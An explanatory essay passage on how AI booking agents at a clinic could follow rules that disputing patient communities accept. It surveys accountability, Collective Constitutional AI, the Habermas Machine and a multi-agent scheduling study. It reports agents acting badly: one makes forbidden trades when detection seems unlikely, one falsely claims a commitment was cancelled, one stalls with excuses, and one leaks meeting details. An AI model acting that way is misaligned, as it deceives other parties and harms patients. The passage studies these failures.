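They also distinguish being accountable from paying a penalty. Suppose a nurse is forbidden to give a controlled drug without a prescription, and loses her bonus if she does. If losing the bonus is the only consequence, the rule has become "don't do it, or pay". A booking agent that makes forbidden trades whenever the chance of detection is low enough treats the ban the same way. An accountable agent, or the person responsible for it, would also have to explain each forbidden trade. There could be a good explanation, such as the nurse giving the drug to save a dying patient.

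The definition doesn't specify whose values to use, so communities A and B can reach opposite verdicts on the same month of bookings and both be correct by the definition. Chopra and Singh expect stakeholders to choose the norms through public argument and voting, with software that shows how far outcomes have moved from those norms. They don't say what should happen to a community that loses the vote.

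Pablo Noriega and colleagues have developed online institutions, which make part of such a system enforceable. People and software agents can act only through the institution, and an action takes effect only if the rules permit it. A calendar built this way could refuse any transfer of a slot without an approved reason, and agents couldn't persuade it to make an exception. It would still accept a cancellation timed so that a partner could book the slot at once, because the rules permit each step by itself. Whoever owns the calendar also writes its rules, so the patients need some say over the owner.

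The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that an agent joining a community with existing rules must be able to find out which ones people enforce, an ability she calls normative competence. In *Normative Modules* (2024), Atrisha Sarkar, Hadfield and colleagues gave language-model agents a component for learning from their peers which of several rival institutions the group treated as authoritative. These agents cooperated more stably than agents without the component.

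Hadfield, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and McKane Andrus had earlier argued that rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare can help newcomers. People apply such "silly rules" often, which gives an observer many chances to see whether a group enforces its norms. For instance, a new booking agent might notice that the others stop dealing with an agent that writes times in the wrong format, and conclude that the group takes its rules seriously.

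Normative competence is most useful where a community has one recognized authority. If community A treats the calendar as the authority and community B treats the doctors as the authority, a competent agent will learn that the clinic has two authorities, but this won't settle who gets the only slot. An agent that learned the rules of a segregated hospital in 1950 would also have been competent in Hadfield's sense. Normative competence therefore complements a fair procedure for making rules but can't replace one.

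### Agreeing for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how a democracy can be stable when its citizens have religious and moral views that will never converge. His answer is an overlapping consensus, in which citizens endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook.

The compromise of taking urgent cases first and the rest in order of request could have this kind of support. Community A could endorse it because it treats equally urgent cases equally, and community B because it relieves the worst suffering, so neither has to adopt the other's reason. Rawls contrasts this kind of support with a truce that lasts only while neither side can win. If community A accepts the rule only because B's patients outnumber its own, it will probably abandon the rule when the numbers change.

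The consensus only has to include reasonable views. For Rawls, these are roughly the views of people who are willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them. The manager who insisted on segregated wards would therefore have no veto. This protects the procedure from people who reject fairness altogether, but someone has to judge who is reasonable, and a majority could misuse that power to silence an inconvenient minority.

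Two papers from 2025 apply similar ideas to AI. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes. Developers could then justify a system's conduct to people who disagree about values, which they can't do by pointing to one user's intentions. Getting everyone to agree about every decision is difficult, so *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Sydney Levine and colleagues, proposes agents that approximate the agreement the parties would reach, using quick rules for some decisions and more demanding methods for others.

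A booking agent could apply the ordinary rule to a patient with a sore knee. For a woman who gave birth yesterday, it might simulate a negotiation between members of communities A and B and follow the likely result. But a simulated negotiator can't complain that the agent misrepresented her, so the clinic would have to ask actual patients about some of the same cases. It would learn most from the cases where the patients disagreed with the simulation.

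### A constitution written by the public

In 2023, for Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to help write a constitution for a language model. The constitution is a list of principles that the model uses during training to criticize and compare its own answers.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant voted on under 4% of the statements. The software found two groups with different voting patterns. The organizers kept statements with broad support in both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

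Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. So it was possible to train a model on the public's principles without any obvious loss of ability.

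The participants lived in one country and did not vote on the finished constitution. The organizers chose the question, the software and the threshold for agreement. The requirement of support in both groups is a bigger limitation for a society that mediates. It excluded, for example, a statement that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. If the clinic used the same procedure, patients might agree that agents should be polite and keep medical records private. But "first come, first served" and "the sickest first" would probably both fail, and the agents would have no guidance on the one question the communities need answered.

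### Drafting a common statement

The Habermas Machine looks for common ground on a single disputed question. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built it from two language models and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who writes about public debate. It works in rounds:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on the question.
2. One model drafts several statements that might express a shared view.
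3. The other model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated vote selects one.
4. Members criticize the statement, and the models use their criticisms to produce a revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation. Participants rated the machine's statements higher than those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants favoured the machine's statements.

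*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that statements revised after criticism won more approval than the first versions, even allowing for the extra time and effort people had spent on them. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities more weight than that. This could help community B if it had only a few patients at the clinic, though a member of community A might reasonably ask who decided to give minorities the extra weight.

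The machine still faces the problems of combining preferences, because a simulated vote still uses a voting rule. Its output is also a text, and people can agree on a text that leaves out what divides them. Both communities might give a high rating to "The clinic should respect those who have waited and care for those in need", but that sentence wouldn't determine who gets the slot. To test whether a statement settles anything, the clinic could ask each community to apply it separately to the same 20 past bookings, then compare their answers.

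Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that tools built to find consensus treat political conflicts as technical problems. The objection has some force at the clinic. If chronically ill patients need the clinic to stop the trade in favours, a statement that everybody can approve may be less useful to them than a clear account of who gains and who loses.

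The fall in division is also hard to interpret. Participants may have learned from one another's reasons, or they may have moved towards a fluent text because it sounded like a settlement. In experiments on chatbot advice, people sometimes followed a recommendation whether or not it came with an argument.

People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the clinic used this kind of deliberation to make rules for its booking agents, the patients who most distrust the agents might stay away, and the resulting statement would look more widely acceptable than it was.

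Participating also takes time, since people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. This could bring in patients who are too ill or busy to attend. But a representative, like an avatar or a simulated negotiator, may argue for something its patient would never say. Patients would need to see what their representatives had agreed to, and have time to withdraw their consent before the rule took effect.

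### Can agents carry out an agreement?

Even a rule that everyone accepts is of little use if the agents can't coordinate well enough to apply it. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, tested honest agents on a simple task, scheduling 30-minute meetings. Each agent managed a different person's calendar. In one set of tests, up to seven students each wanted a meeting with the same professor. In another, the professor had to find one time to meet with up to seven teaching assistants together.

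A run succeeded if everyone agreed on the times and kept their existing commitments. The researchers ran each setting ten times, either with GPT-5.4 for every agent or with Claude Opus 4.8 for one of them, usually the professor's. For the group meeting, they compared three ways of communicating:

| How the agents communicated | Models | Success with 3 assistants | Success with 5 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
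| in pairs, with a separate memory for each conversation | all GPT-5.4 | 50% | 30% |
| | one Claude | 0% | 0% |
| in pairs, with one memory for all conversations | all GPT-5.4 | 70% | 50% |
| | one Claude | 100% | 90% |
| in a group channel | all GPT-5.4 | 90% | 60% |
| | one Claude | 90% | 80% |

With separate memories, the Claude agent collected everyone's availability but then couldn't combine the replies. Sometimes different assistants recorded different times for the same meeting. A shared memory largely solved this problem, but in the tests with individual meetings it also led the professor's agent to send updates to students who weren't part of the meeting. At a clinic, that could reveal one patient's appointment to another. In the group channel, agents began writing replies before they had seen the latest message, so they didn't respond to what the others had just said.

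With only ten runs per setting, a difference of 10 percentage points may be due to chance. The larger differences show that how agents communicate can matter as much as their intentions. Even with one student and one professor, GPT-5.4 agents exchanged an average of 162 messages when they had separate memories, partly because they kept thanking each other after booking the meeting.

These experiments measure scheduling rather than morality, so a run could succeed with a time that suited the professor and inconvenienced everyone else. But one finding bears on the clinic's dispute. When several students wanted separate meetings, the professor's agent typically gave slots to whoever asked first, and turned away later students even when it could have rearranged earlier bookings to fit them in. Its instructions contained no specific guidelines for dealing with other agents. So agents can end up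 applying something like community A's rule by default, without anyone deciding that it is fair.

Dishonest agents made matters worse. In one test, an agent falsely told another that a commitment in its calendar had been cancelled. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, the lie worked in every run. A booking agent could use the same trick to take a slot from a patient who still planned to come. Neither a fair rule nor an honest majority would prevent this.

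Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a layer of software that manages an agent's dealings with other agents. It would verify identities, deliver messages in a consistent order and screen suspicious ones. It would also enforce shared rules about who may say what and when, and keep records that institutions could use to investigate misconduct. Chugh and colleagues leave open who should make the policies that those institutions enforce, and communities A and B disagree about this.

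### When a group rejects the result

In another scheduling test, one agent kept making excuses for why its principal couldn't attend. The group often postponed or cancelled its meeting because nobody had specified how many people had to agree before the rest could go ahead. Communities A and B would face the same problem if they tried to agree on a booking rule without first deciding what happens when one of them refuses.

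Giving each community a veto protects minorities, but its effect depends on which rule applies until the communities agree. If agents keep trading favours until both communities accept a replacement, patients whose agents are owed many favours gain from every week of delay. If the clinic allocates slots by lottery until then, neither community gets its preferred rule by refusing to compromise. The temporary rule therefore affects the final one, and the clinic should choose it before anyone knows who will benefit from holding out.

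Majority voting prevents deadlock but leaves the minority unprotected. A right of appeal to someone outside the vote can reduce that danger, as it did when Black patients, doctors and dentists in Greensboro sued their hospitals. Patients can also leave if they can reach another clinic.

A community may also reject the procedure itself. Liao and colleagues suggest that the advisor may need another layer of argument to rank the values, but the parties could disagree about the rules for that layer too. Kelsen's chain of legal authorizations has the same structure, and it ends with a norm that people presuppose. In practice, the clinic would stop at an institution whose authority most patients already recognize, such as its board, a health regulator or a court. If community A doesn't recognize that institution either, someone still has to allocate the Thursday slot. The clinic should then tell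 A's patients that it is using its authority, rather than claim that they agreed.
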